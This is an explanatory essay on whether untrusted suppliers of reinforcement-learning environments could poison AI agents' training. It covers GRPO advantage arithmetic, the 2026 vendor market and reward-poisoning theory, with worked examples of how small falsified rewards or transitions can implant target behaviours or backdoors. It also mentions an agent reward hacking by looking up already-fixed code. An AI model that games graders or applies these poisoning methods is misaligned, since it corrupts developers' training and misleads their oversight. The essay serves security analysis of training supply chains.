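# Can untrusted environment providers shape what AI agents learn?

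## How agents learn from environments that other people supply

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, attempts a task and receives a numerical grade, and a training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make well-graded behaviour more likely. The method has been used in games and robotics for decades, and it is important today because it is used to train large language models. OpenAI used it to train its o1 model on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and AI companies have since used it to train agents that operate office software, search documents and write programs over many steps.

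Such an agent needs an environment to practise in, which consists of tasks, a world that responds to its actions, tools to call and a grader (a program, a model or a person) to score the result. AI developers build some environments themselves, buy some from vendors, take some from open collections and create some from their users' activity. An environment provider is anyone who supplies or operates part of an environment. A malicious provider might attempt poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting what a model trains on so that it learns something the attacker wants. How much the provider could achieve depends on how the learning works and which parts of it the provider can affect.

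### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. At each step the agent is in a state, s, which contains everything about the situation that bears on what happens next. The agent chooses an action, a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a). One complete attempt, from the starting state to the final reward, is an episode. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a | s), and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

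E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

For a chess program, the state is the board position. For a language model repairing software, the state is the text so far (the instructions, the files it has opened, and the output of the commands it has run). The action is the next stretch of text, which may be a command. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe some typical cases. In one, the task points to a code repository with a failing test, the environment provides an operating system and tools, and the grader reruns the tests when the agent finishes. In another, the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on an imitation of Airbnb.

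Practitioners often use "environment" to mean only the simulated software, and count the task and its grader separately. The older academic usage also includes the starting states, the world's responses and the reward function. The wider usage is better for security questions because it shows how much a provider can control. Someone who supplies a complete environment supplies every term of the Markov decision process except the policy.

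*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, compares the two main kinds of grader. A rule-based grader is a fixed program that compares an answer with a key or runs a test, and the rewards it gives are called verifiable rewards. A learned grader is a second model, trained on human preferences or labels and used where no program can check the work. The guide recommends a fixed program wherever possible because it takes little compute and returns the same score every time, whereas a learned grader is an approximation with flaws that the policy can exploit. This is sound advice for avoiding accidental errors, but it helps less against a hostile provider, because a program with a wrong answer key also returns the same score every time.

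The reward is a single number, but it can greatly change how a model behaves. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model at the Chinese company DeepSeek with rule-based rewards for correct final answers and for format, without grading the content of its reasoning. The model's accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check and revise its own work, which nobody had demonstrated to it in that run.

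### How a score becomes a change in behaviour

The step from score to changed behaviour is worth following in detail, since any false reward has to pass through it. Much of the training on verifiable rewards uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the de facto algorithm for the purpose. The model attempts the same task several times, the grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm turns each score rᵢ into an advantage, a measure of how the attempt compares with the rest of its group:

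Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

If a model makes eight attempts and one passes the test, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. (This calculation divides by the number of attempts when computing the variance, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does; software that divides by seven instead of eight gets +2.47 and −0.35.) The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the successful attempt more probable and the text of the failures slightly less probable.

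Clipping limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The penalty's coefficient has varied widely, from 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* to 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the work by Guo and colleagues.

If all eight attempts receive the same score, whether they all passed or all failed, every rᵢ equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system that discards such tasks and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of tasks with mixed results.

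The formula counts only differences within the group, so a provider who adds a point to every attempt changes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of those differences. If eight attempts all deserve 0.50, the model learns nothing from them, but if one gets 0.51, its advantage is again about +2.65, the same as for a lone success among seven failures. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which barely matters at this size.) A provider can therefore influence training with a tiny false reward when the honest scores would have tied.

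Training also reinforces each instance of a rewarded behaviour more strongly when that behaviour is rarer. When a share p of the attempts earns 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). A single success has an advantage of 3.87 in a group of 16 attempts, the size used in *DeepSeek-R1*, and 7.94 in a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*.

Finally, when the grader scores only the outcome, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt, regardless of which part earned the reward. If a passing attempt includes a needless step, that step becomes more likely along with the useful ones. Over many tasks, such coincidences tend to cancel out unless the step stays correlated with the reward, and a provider who sets the rewards can maintain that correlation.

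### What training can and cannot strengthen

This kind of training can reward a behaviour only if it appears in the model's own attempts, so it can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes. A behaviour with probability q on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − q)^G chance of appearing at least once in a group of G attempts. At q = 1%, that is about 8% for a group of eight and 47% for a group of 64. At q = 0.01%, it is about 0.6% even for a group of 64. Honest builders face the same limit. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 tries. The limit does protect against hostile providers, but only when the behaviour they want to teach is foreign to the model.

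Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add to what a model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training by letting each try the same problems many times, and found that the original model could already produce all the reasoning paths of the trained one. On this view, reinforcement learning makes good answers more frequent but adds no new reasoning paths.

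Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) defend the contrary view in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with a calculation. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem with probability 0.3⁵, about 0.0024, so it will probably fail in all of 128 attempts. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, about 0.168, or one success in six. To test the idea, they trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

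The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A probability of 0.0024 is small but not zero, and whether its growth to 0.168 counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. The limit applies to individual steps, so a provider trying to poison a model might get it to practise each step separately and produce a sequence that no test of the original model would have shown. Honest developers build up abilities in a similar way, since tasks with a pass rate of zero can become learnable after some training on easier ones.

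Demonstrations are another way to extend what a model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) first identifies problems at the edge of a model's ability, then gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. In three model families, this improved results both on a single attempt and on the best of 256 attempts, which is the usual rough measure of what a model can do at all.

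### What a provider controls

Few providers hold the entire environment. The table sets out the parts that one may hold, and what each part gives it influence over.

| Part of the environment | What the provider can influence |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Which situations the agent practises in, how often and in what order |
| Reward | Which of the behaviours that the agent tries become more common, and which die out |
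| The world's responses | Which actions succeed, and so which ones an honest grader rewards |
| Tool outputs | What the agent reads in the middle of an episode, and what it does next as a result |
| Other agents (simulated users, partners, opponents) | Which ways of dealing with others pay off, and what cues the agent meets |
| Demonstrations | What the agent imitates, including things it would never have tried |

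The most obvious way for a provider to shape what agents learn is to control the reward, but controlling how the environment responds to their actions can have a similar effect. For example, a supplier of simulated office software might have no say in the scoring but supply an export function that fails on most routes and works on the route the supplier prefers. Agents that take that route will finish more tasks, and an honest grader will reward them for it.

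Different firms may supply different parts of a training environment. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes how a purchase in July 2026 brought these parts under one owner. Mercor, a training-data company, has a network of experts who write the tasks and the checks on whether an agent completed them. Deeptune makes the simulated workplace software in which the tasks run. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, explained the purchase by writing that "a model can learn almost any task that can be clearly defined and scored". Foody has a commercial interest in this claim, but if it is even roughly right, it also applies to tasks that the developer never meant to set.

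The last row of the table is not fully separate from the others, because developers also collect successful episodes from an environment and use them as demonstrations for another model or for an earlier stage of training. Vendors often cannot tell how developers use their product, and a hostile vendor would have the same difficulty. One founder told Barber and Denain that the question would be "pretty hard to answer".

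### Four different results

An attacker could have quite different goals for an agent, such as one that repairs software. Evidence that one goal is possible is little help in judging whether the others are.

The crudest result of an attack is worse performance, such as an agent that fixes fewer bugs. A drop in quality is weak evidence of an attack, since training without an attacker also causes such drops. Wang and colleagues found that optimizing the average reward can raise the overall score while some skills get worse.

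A more precise attacker wants the agent to take a specific action. For example, when several software libraries would work, the attacker may want the agent to pick a particular one. Anyone who suspects this can repeatedly give the agent that choice and count how often it picks that library.

Counting which libraries an agent chooses in tests does not reveal a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. The agent chooses libraries impartially in every ordinary test, and the tester does not know which trigger would change its choices.

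A provider's most ambitious aim is to change the agent's dispositions or goals. A disposition is a tendency that shows across many tasks, including tasks unlike those in training. An agent would have acquired one if it learned to exploit weak tests in code and then also cut corners in spreadsheets and letters to customers. Saying that an agent has a goal is a stronger claim, because it means the agent pursues some outcome by different means in different situations. It would begin to make sense to say an agent had the goal of promoting a vendor if it chose the vendor's library when programming, praised the vendor in conversation and steered purchases to it. One repeated action, however reliable, is not enough to show a disposition or a goal.

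### Who supplies environments in 2026

The trade in environments is new and has grown fast. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Scale AI, an established data company, wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments.

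Much of the supply of training environments comes from small specialist vendors. Bespoke Labs builds simulated companies with code, support tickets and email. In July 2026 it announced $40 million in funding, including an earlier round (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato, which simulates office jobs, raised $16 million in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

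Halluminate, a company with nine employees, makes environments for financial work. Its chief executive says that four of the top five closed-source US laboratories are paying customers (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Two founders who spoke to Barber and Denain estimated that exclusive contracts cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so laboratories have good reason to accept environments that their competitors also use. A corrupted environment from a popular vendor could therefore reach several of the leading models, and in Halluminate's case an intruder would only have to breach a very small firm.

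Environments also come from sources other than vendors. Developers have in-house teams, and companies such as Salesforce or Slack are natural partners for environments that imitate their own products. The company Prime Intellect runs a public Environments Hub and has offered bounties for contributions. It also lets customers train their own agents, as its founders explain in Sequoia Capital's interview *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. On hosted training services of this kind, the customer can supply the tasks and the grader. Some products also learn from use. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, can build training tasks from user data, so its users become a kind of provider without much noticing it.

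Buyers inspect the environments they receive, but they already struggle to catch accidental defects. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to growth, and one laboratory researcher complained of a large number of useless, buggy imitation websites. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task. In one example, the agent looked up later versions of a code repository, where the bug had already been fixed. That loophole was accidental, but the training algorithm would have treated one planted deliberately in exactly the same way. This is the best reason to take the threat seriously before anyone has carried it out.

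### Are there known cases?

There appears to be no public case of an environment provider deliberately poisoning the training of an AI agent.

The nearest incident on record is a data theft at Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In spring 2026 a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services, and Mercor was among the thousands of companies affected. A second group later claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). No tampering with tasks or graders has come to light. But Mercor's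 experts write both, and intruders who can copy such material may sometimes be able to change it, so an honest provider could unknowingly supply tampered tasks or graders.

Security researchers treat related attacks as a practical concern. Writing for Microsoft in *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. These attacks target parts of the supply chain other than environments, but a dataset of demonstrations is similar to an environment that produces them.

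The lack of known attacks by providers is hard to interpret. A vendor that depends on a few large customers has a lot to lose by cheating them, so perhaps none has tried. But attacks could also have gone unnoticed or unreported, because contracts in this market are confidential, a successful backdoor would be designed not to affect ordinary tests, and a laboratory that found a corrupted grader might well mistake it for an ordinary bug. For now, nearly everything known about what a hostile provider could do comes from mathematics and from experiments in which researchers play the attacker.

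## The theory of poisoned rewards: when a chosen behaviour can be taught and when it cannot

The mathematics comes from research, begun in 2008, on how a teacher could alter an agent's rewards to lead it to a chosen policy. The same equations apply when the teacher is an attacker. Most of that research dealt with agents that plan from a finished set of rewards. The present theory starts from two papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, which dealt with agents that learn as they go. Both concluded that an attacker can often teach any behaviour they like. Later work has found cases in which the attacker cannot, at least not without extensive tampering.

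### The attacker's problem

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, treat the attack as an optimization problem. The attacker knows the environment's true rewards R and transition probabilities P, and has a target policy π†, the behaviour they want the agent to learn. They look for the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target policy the best one by a margin ε:

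minimize ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε for every other policy π

Here R̂ stands for the poisoned rewards and ρ̂(π) for the average reward per step that policy π earns under them. ‖·‖ is the size of the change, for instance the largest change to any single reward. An attacker who can alter only how the world responds solves the same problem with P̂ and P in place of R̂ and R.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to compare the target policy only with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies but only 100 neighbours. The reward problem then becomes a convex program with linear constraints, which they solved in under a second for 100 states.

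This program always has a solution. Whatever the target policy, some change to the rewards makes it optimal. The size of the change depends on a quantity that the attacker can calculate for each state s and each non-target action a:

χ(s, a) = max(0, [ρ(π†{s; a}) − ρ(π†) + ε] / μ(s))

The neighbour π†{s; a} takes action a in state s and otherwise follows the target, and μ(s) is the share of time the neighbour spends in s. The numerator is the neighbour's true advantage over the target, plus the margin. An attacker can succeed by lowering the reward of every non-target action by its χ and leaving the target's rewards unchanged, so the smallest successful change to the rewards has size at most ‖χ‖. Its size is also at least α/2 times the largest χ, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how little the agent's present state and action affect where it goes next.

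The smallest example has one state and two actions. Action A has a true reward of 0.8 and B has 0.5, and the attacker wants B to appear better by 0.1. Then χ is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the attacker can report 0.4 for A and leave B unchanged. They can also take 0.2 from A and add 0.2 to B, so that the agent sees 0.6 and 0.7. With one state, α equals 1 and the lower bound on the largest change is 0.2, so no attack can succeed with a smaller one.

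It is harder to steer an agent by changing the environment's transitions, meaning how it responds to actions, than by changing rewards. If every state and action gives the same reward, no change to the transitions will work, because the attacker gains nothing by sending the agent to a different state. Where rewards differ, Rakhsha and colleagues make non-target actions more likely to lead to the state with the lowest expected future reward. In their simulation of a four-state world, such attacks became impossible once the margin exceeded 0.85, whereas reward attacks worked at every margin they tried, though larger margins required larger changes. A supplier of simulated software who has no control over the scoring is limited to the weaker transition attacks. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, an extended version of the paper, Rakhsha, Radanovic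 and colleagues (2020) also let the attacker change rewards and transitions together, and found that this required less overall change than altering either alone.

### Why attacks on learners are cheap

An attacker can mislead an agent that plans from a finished table of rewards by falsifying the table once. If the agent instead learns from rewards one at a time, the attacker has to falsify them as they arrive. The natural measure of the attacker's effort is then the total corruption, which is the sum of the differences between true and reported rewards over all of training.

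Suppose the agent in the example chooses between A and B for 100,000 rounds. When the agent picks A, the attacker reports a reward of 0.4, which is 0.4 below the true value. When the agent picks B, the attacker reports the true 0.5. The agent soon settles on B but still tries A occasionally to check its estimate. If it tries A 500 times, the total corruption is 500 × 0.4 = 200, or an average of 0.002 per round. The split lie changes each reward by only 0.2, but it does so in every round, so the total corruption is 20,000. The attacker does best to lie only when the agent deviates from the target, because a learner that converges deviates less and less often.

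Rakhsha and colleagues make this precise with the notion of regret, which is the difference between what the agent would have earned by following the best policy throughout and what it did earn. Most learning algorithms with a theoretical guarantee are "no-regret" algorithms: their total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In the poisoned environment the target is the best policy by a margin ε, so deviations from it add to the agent's regret, and an agent with little regret cannot have deviated often. The expected number of deviations is at most

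(μ_max / ε) × (expected regret + 2‖V‖)

where μ_max is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target, and ‖V‖ is a constant that does not grow with the length of training. In the example, each try of A costs the agent 0.1 in apparent reward, so 500 tries correspond to a regret of 50.

This means that attacking a good learner takes less total change to the rewards than attacking a bad one. The attack also needs less change per round in a longer training run. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for several standard algorithms, a run 100 times as long contains only ten times as many deviations. The attacker in the example would change the rewards by a total of 2,000 over ten million rounds, or 0.0002 per round.

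Rakhsha and colleagues simulated attacks on a standard learner in the four-state world. When the attack left the rewards for the target behaviour unchanged, the average change it made to the reward per step fell towards zero. When it altered those rewards too, the changes kept accumulating at a steady rate, even though the largest change to any single reward was smaller.

Bigger lies can require less total corruption. If the attacker reports 0 for A instead of 0.4, the apparent margin rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the same regret of 50 allows only 100 tries. Changing each score by 0.8 then adds up to 80, down from 200. Total corruption is therefore a poor guide to how easily a developer would notice the attack, since a change of 0.8 is easier to spot in any one score than a change of 0.4. But a developer who checks only a few scores could miss the false ones, because if 500 of 100,000 rounds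 have false scores, a random check of 100 rounds has about a 39% chance of including any.

### When each lie has to be small

Many graders can return only scores between 0 and 1, and a careful developer might discard scores far from the rest. The other founding paper, *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), covers attackers who can change each reward by at most a fixed amount Δ.

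The learner in this case uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a factor γ. An attacker who adds the maximum Δ at every step therefore raises the total by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ). In the long run, no attack can push an estimate further than this from its true value, up or down. To reverse the order of two actions, an attacker can lower the estimate for the better one and raise the estimate for the worse one, each by at most this amount. So if the best action in every state beats the runner-up by more than 2Δ/(1 − γ), the agent eventually learns the correct policy whatever the attacker does.

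Zhang and colleagues also prove that if Δ exceeds (1 + γ)g/2, an attack exists that enforces the target policy in all but a finite number of steps. Here g is the largest amount by which the attacker's preferred action is worse than the best alternative in any state that matters to the attacker.

One worked example is a row of five positions, with a reward of 1 at the right-hand end and a penalty of 0.1 per move. The attacker wants an agent at the left-hand end to keep walking into the wall. With γ = 0.9, the agent is safe if Δ is below 0.0069, and a successful attack is guaranteed to exist if Δ is above 0.132. Neither theorem applies between those values, but attacks with Δ = 0.1 succeeded in the experiments.

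An attacker who can see the agent's table succeeds much faster. When the false reward depended only on the agent's current state and action, with Δ = 0.2, the agent did not match the target for about 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. With Δ = 1 and an adaptive attack, which also uses the agent's current estimates, that number fell to about 30, and an attack that Zhang and colleagues tuned by reinforcement learning cut it to 13. The larger Δ does not explain most of this difference, because attacks without access to the table improved little as Δ grew. An attacker without that access has to wait for the agent to reach the relevant states by chance, which can take time exponential in the number of states. An adaptive attacker rewards steps towards one target state after another, starting with the most distant, and needs only polynomial time if the target states are few. An environment vendor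 would not normally see inside a customer's model, so the slower kind of attack is more realistic.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their safety result that designers should choose rewards that leave a large gap between right and wrong actions. This advice suits a coding task in which working code scores 1 and broken code scores 0. It does not help with a choice between two software libraries that both pass the tests, because the gap between their unpoisoned rewards is zero, so the safe level of Δ is also zero. A commercially motivated supplier would most like to influence choices of this kind.

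### Attackers who start with no knowledge

Both founding papers assume that the attacker knows the environment. A vendor that built the environment mostly does, but a tool operator or a user who gives ratings may not. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. Its attacker knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm and sees only the states, the actions and the true rewards. Learners train in the same environment one after another, as several customers' agents might.

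The attacker begins by replacing every reward with the result of a coin toss, which makes the first few learners explore the environment for the attacker. A learner with a performance guarantee has to try every action many times. If it hardly ever tried one, it would behave in almost the same way whether that action was slightly better or slightly worse than the rest, and it would end up with a poor policy in one of those cases. As the learners explore, the attacker records the true rewards and transitions and rules out environments that do not fit them.

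Once the remaining possibilities are close enough together, the attacker calculates a penalty for each non-target action that is large enough in all of them, and applies it to every later learner. The number of learners used in the survey grows only logarithmically with the total number of learners, so their share of the total change to rewards approaches zero as the series gets longer. For later learners, the penalty per deviation is at most m larger than a fully informed attacker would use, where m is a tolerance the attacker chooses.

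The bound can require a very large number of observations, because the number grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴. This factor is 10,000 at γ = 0.9 and 100 million at γ = 0.99, and long tasks need a γ close to 1. Training scores that look random would also be easy to notice. Environment vendors don't need the survey, because they can run their own agent in the product before they sell it. The result matters more for outsiders, because it shows that they can learn how the environment works even if they don't know at the start.

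### When actions share features

In all the results so far, the agent keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, so the attacker can corrupt one without changing the others. In a large world, any practical agent instead describes actions by their features and generalizes from one to another, which can hinder the attacker.

Suppose an agent describes software libraries by two numbers, for speed and ease of use. Library X has the features (1, 0), Y has (0, 1) and Z has (0.5, 0.5). The agent predicts each library's reward by multiplying its features by two learned weights, w₁ and w₂, and adding the results. It therefore predicts w₁ for X, w₂ for Y and (w₁ + w₂)/2 for Z. Z's predicted reward is always the average of the other two, so it cannot be higher than both. The attacker can change the weights by reporting any rewards they like, as often as they like, but they cannot make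 Z strictly the best choice.

Most resistant cases are less absolute. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) was the first paper to show that some environments of this kind resist attacks that make only a small total change to the rewards. (A bandit is a decision problem with a single state, like the choice between A and B.) Its example has a target action with features (0, 1) and two rivals with features (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the target's reward is 1 and the rivals' rewards are 3 and 1.

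An attack that changes the rewards only slightly in total would have to leave the target's reward alone, because the agent is supposed to choose the target in nearly every round. This unaltered feedback would then keep the second weight near 1. For any first weight w, the rivals' predicted rewards are 2 + w and 2 − w. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, which is higher than the target's 1.

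The attacker can still succeed by changing the rewards more. With the weights (0, −1), the target's reward is −1 and each rival's is −2, so the target has the highest reward. But any weights that rank the target first make its reward negative. The attacker has to take more than 1 off the reward in nearly every round, or more than 100,000 over 100,000 rounds. When researchers call an environment "unattackable" or "intrinsically robust", they generally mean that an attack would require changes this large, and only in special cases like the midpoint that it would be impossible.

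Without the second rival, the attacker can succeed, because the weights (−2, 1) leave the target at its true reward of 1 and lower the remaining rival's reward to 0. Wang and colleagues prove that if actions share no features, as in an ordinary bandit, the attacker can always succeed while altering the rewards little in total.

### A complete test for linear decision processes

An agent that repairs software makes a long series of choices, and each affects the situations it meets later. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to such series. It studies linear Markov decision processes, in which each combination of state and action has a vector of d features, φ(s, a). The reward at step h of an episode is φ(s, a)·θₕ, where θₕ is a vector of weights, and the probabilities of the next state also depend linearly on the features. The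 features can be arbitrarily complex and may come from a neural network.

They call such an environment attackable, for a given target policy, if an attacker facing any no-regret learner can make it follow the target in all but a vanishing share of T episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. To find out whether this is so, one looks for false weights θ†ₕ that solve a convex quadratic program, a type of optimization problem for which reliable software exists:

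maximize ε subject to

- Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε, for every state s that the target policy visits and every other action a
- φ(s, π†(s))·θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s))·θₕ, for every state that the target policy visits
- ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d, at every step h

Q† is the total reward the agent would expect over the rest of the episode after taking an action, under the false weights. The inequality for Q† makes the target action look better than any other by at least ε in every state the target policy reaches. The equation in the middle keeps the rewards for target actions at their true values, so the attacker changes nothing while the agent follows the target policy. The limit on ‖θ†ₕ‖ keeps the false rewards on the same scale as real ones. Without some such limit, an attacker could overcome many obstacles by using absurdly large numbers.

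If ε* is the largest ε that these constraints allow, then the environment is attackable if and only if ε* > 0.

One direction of the proof repeats the argument about deviations. If ε* is positive, the attacker replaces the reward with one computed from the false weights whenever the agent leaves the target policy, and leaves the reward alone otherwise. All the rewards then appear to the agent to come from a single consistent environment in which the target is the best policy. A no-regret learner will deviate at most about (regret)/ε* times, and each deviation requires a bounded amount of poisoning.

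It is harder to prove the other direction, that a target with a negative ε* resists attack. Suppose ε* is negative, but an attacker gets a learner to follow the target almost all the time while altering only a small share of the rewards. The learner has then seen the target's rewards in nearly every episode, and almost all of them were honest, so its estimates for the target are close to the truth. Because it keeps choosing the target, the target must also score at least as high as every alternative under those estimates. The estimates therefore provide a set of weights that satisfies the constraints with an ε of zero or more, which contradicts the assumption that ε* is negative. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove this for LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm with no special defences, although they give it a stronger pull towards small weights than its inventors did. The case ε* = 0 also counts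 as resistant, by a further argument.

The earlier examples illustrate all three cases. If the true weights for library Z are 0.8 and 0.2, Z truly earns 0.5, so the false weights must add up to 1. The larger of them is then at least 0.5, and ε* is 0. In the example of Wang and colleagues, the target stays at 1 while the better rival cannot go below 2, so ε* is −1. Suppose the libraries also have a third feature, which is 0.5 for Z and 0 for the others and has a true weight of 0. The false weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) leave Z at 0.5 and bring X and Y down to 0.2. So ε* is at least 0.3, and Z, which no attacker could promote before, is now easy to promote.

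The theorem's result on vulnerability is stronger than its result on resistance. If ε* is positive, every no-regret learner is vulnerable. If ε* is zero or negative, it follows only that at least one no-regret learner resists, so a developer who uses a different algorithm cannot assume the same protection.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also give a version of the program for an attacker who would accept any of several actions in a state, provided that the acceptable policies visit the same states. A vendor may be able to get the agent to use any one of its five libraries even if it would fail to make the agent use a particular one.

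One attack designed for attackers who do not know the environment has two stages. The attacker first steers the learner towards the target behaviour while gathering data, then switches to fixed penalties for deviating from it. Under extra conditions, the total cost grows no faster than about T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes, so 16 times as many episodes raise it about eightfold at most. Failing to find an attack by this calculation does not prove that the environment is safe, since another design might work. The switch between stages may also reveal the attack. Wang and colleagues, whose attack on bandits also has two stages, acknowledge that a learner equipped to detect changes in its rewards could notice the switch.

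### Tests on simulated machines

The theorem is exact only when rewards and transitions are linear in the features, and few interesting environments meet that condition. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore tested it on three standard control problems: Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional running robot; MountainCar, a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill; and Pendulum, a pendulum that must be swung upright and balanced. For each problem, they trained a neural network to produce features that make it approximately linear, then calculated ε* from the result.

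The feature-learning method is partly random, so different runs on the same problem gave different signs of ε*. The experiment used 100 representations of each problem with a positive ε*, labelled vulnerable, and 100 with a zero or negative ε*, labelled robust. Each was then attacked for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the agent's final behaviour matched the prediction.

| Problem | What the attacker wanted | Labelled vulnerable: attack succeeded | Labelled robust: attack failed |
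|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum out sideways | 97% | 93% |

They also checked whether the total amount of reward tampering levelled off over time, which should happen only in vulnerable cases. It levelled off in all the vulnerable cases, but not in 92% to 95% of the robust ones.

These are good results for a theory applied outside its assumptions, but its errors are more often in the direction that matters for safety. In 7% to 12% of the cases labelled robust, the agent did what the attacker wanted.

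Whether a problem is labelled robust also depends on the features used to represent it. The same simulated cheetah, with the same body and physics, counted as vulnerable under some sets of features and robust under others. To get enough of both kinds, the researchers stopped the feature learning early in some runs, and they note that the representations grow more alike as it converges. Some of the robustness may therefore come from stopping early, and more training might remove it. Developers should also treat the theoretical guarantee as covering only the linear representation. In the paper's conclusion, the researchers describe accurately predicting attacks in the original environments, but in the theoretical section they warn that the guarantee may not hold there.

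### What carries over to large networks

No comparable theorem appears to exist for large neural networks such as language models. The proofs assume fixed features and a learner with a regret guarantee, but a language model's features change as it trains, and methods such as GRPO have no such guarantee. The remaining question is which parts of the reasoning depend on those assumptions.

An attacker may need to falsify only one score to reverse what training teaches. Suppose a model trained with GRPO attempts a task eight times, using method B, worth 0.5, in seven attempts and method A, worth 0.8, in one. Honest scores would give the attempt with A an advantage of about +2.65. If the attacker reports 0.4 for it instead, the advantage becomes −2.65, and training pushes the model away from A as strongly as it should have pushed it towards A. A report of 0.49 would have the same effect, since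 GRPO ignores the scale of the differences. Once all eight attempts use B, the honest scores are tied and the attacker has nothing to falsify.

After an attack, the language model is harder to correct than the learners in the theorems. A no-regret algorithm keeps retrying neglected actions, so honest rewards would eventually reverse the damage if the attacker left. GRPO does not ensure that neglected actions are retried. If the probability of A has fallen to 0.01%, only about one group of eight in 1,250 contains an attempt with A, so honest scores can rarely correct the damage. The attacker faces the same difficulty at the start if the model rarely tries the target behaviour. The theorems leave out this obstacle because their learners try every action.

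The resistance results are less likely to carry over to large language models. They depend on the agent having too few features to tell the target apart from mixtures of its rivals, and a single extra feature was enough to make library Z attackable. A large language model reads the library's name, its documentation and the surrounding code, so it can tell one library from another. In this respect it resembles the agent with separate estimates, which is always attackable. This analogy could fail because large networks generalize. A false reward for one behaviour may strengthen or weaken others that the attacker never considered, which might spoil the attack or make it easier to notice. Experiments are needed to show how much this matters.

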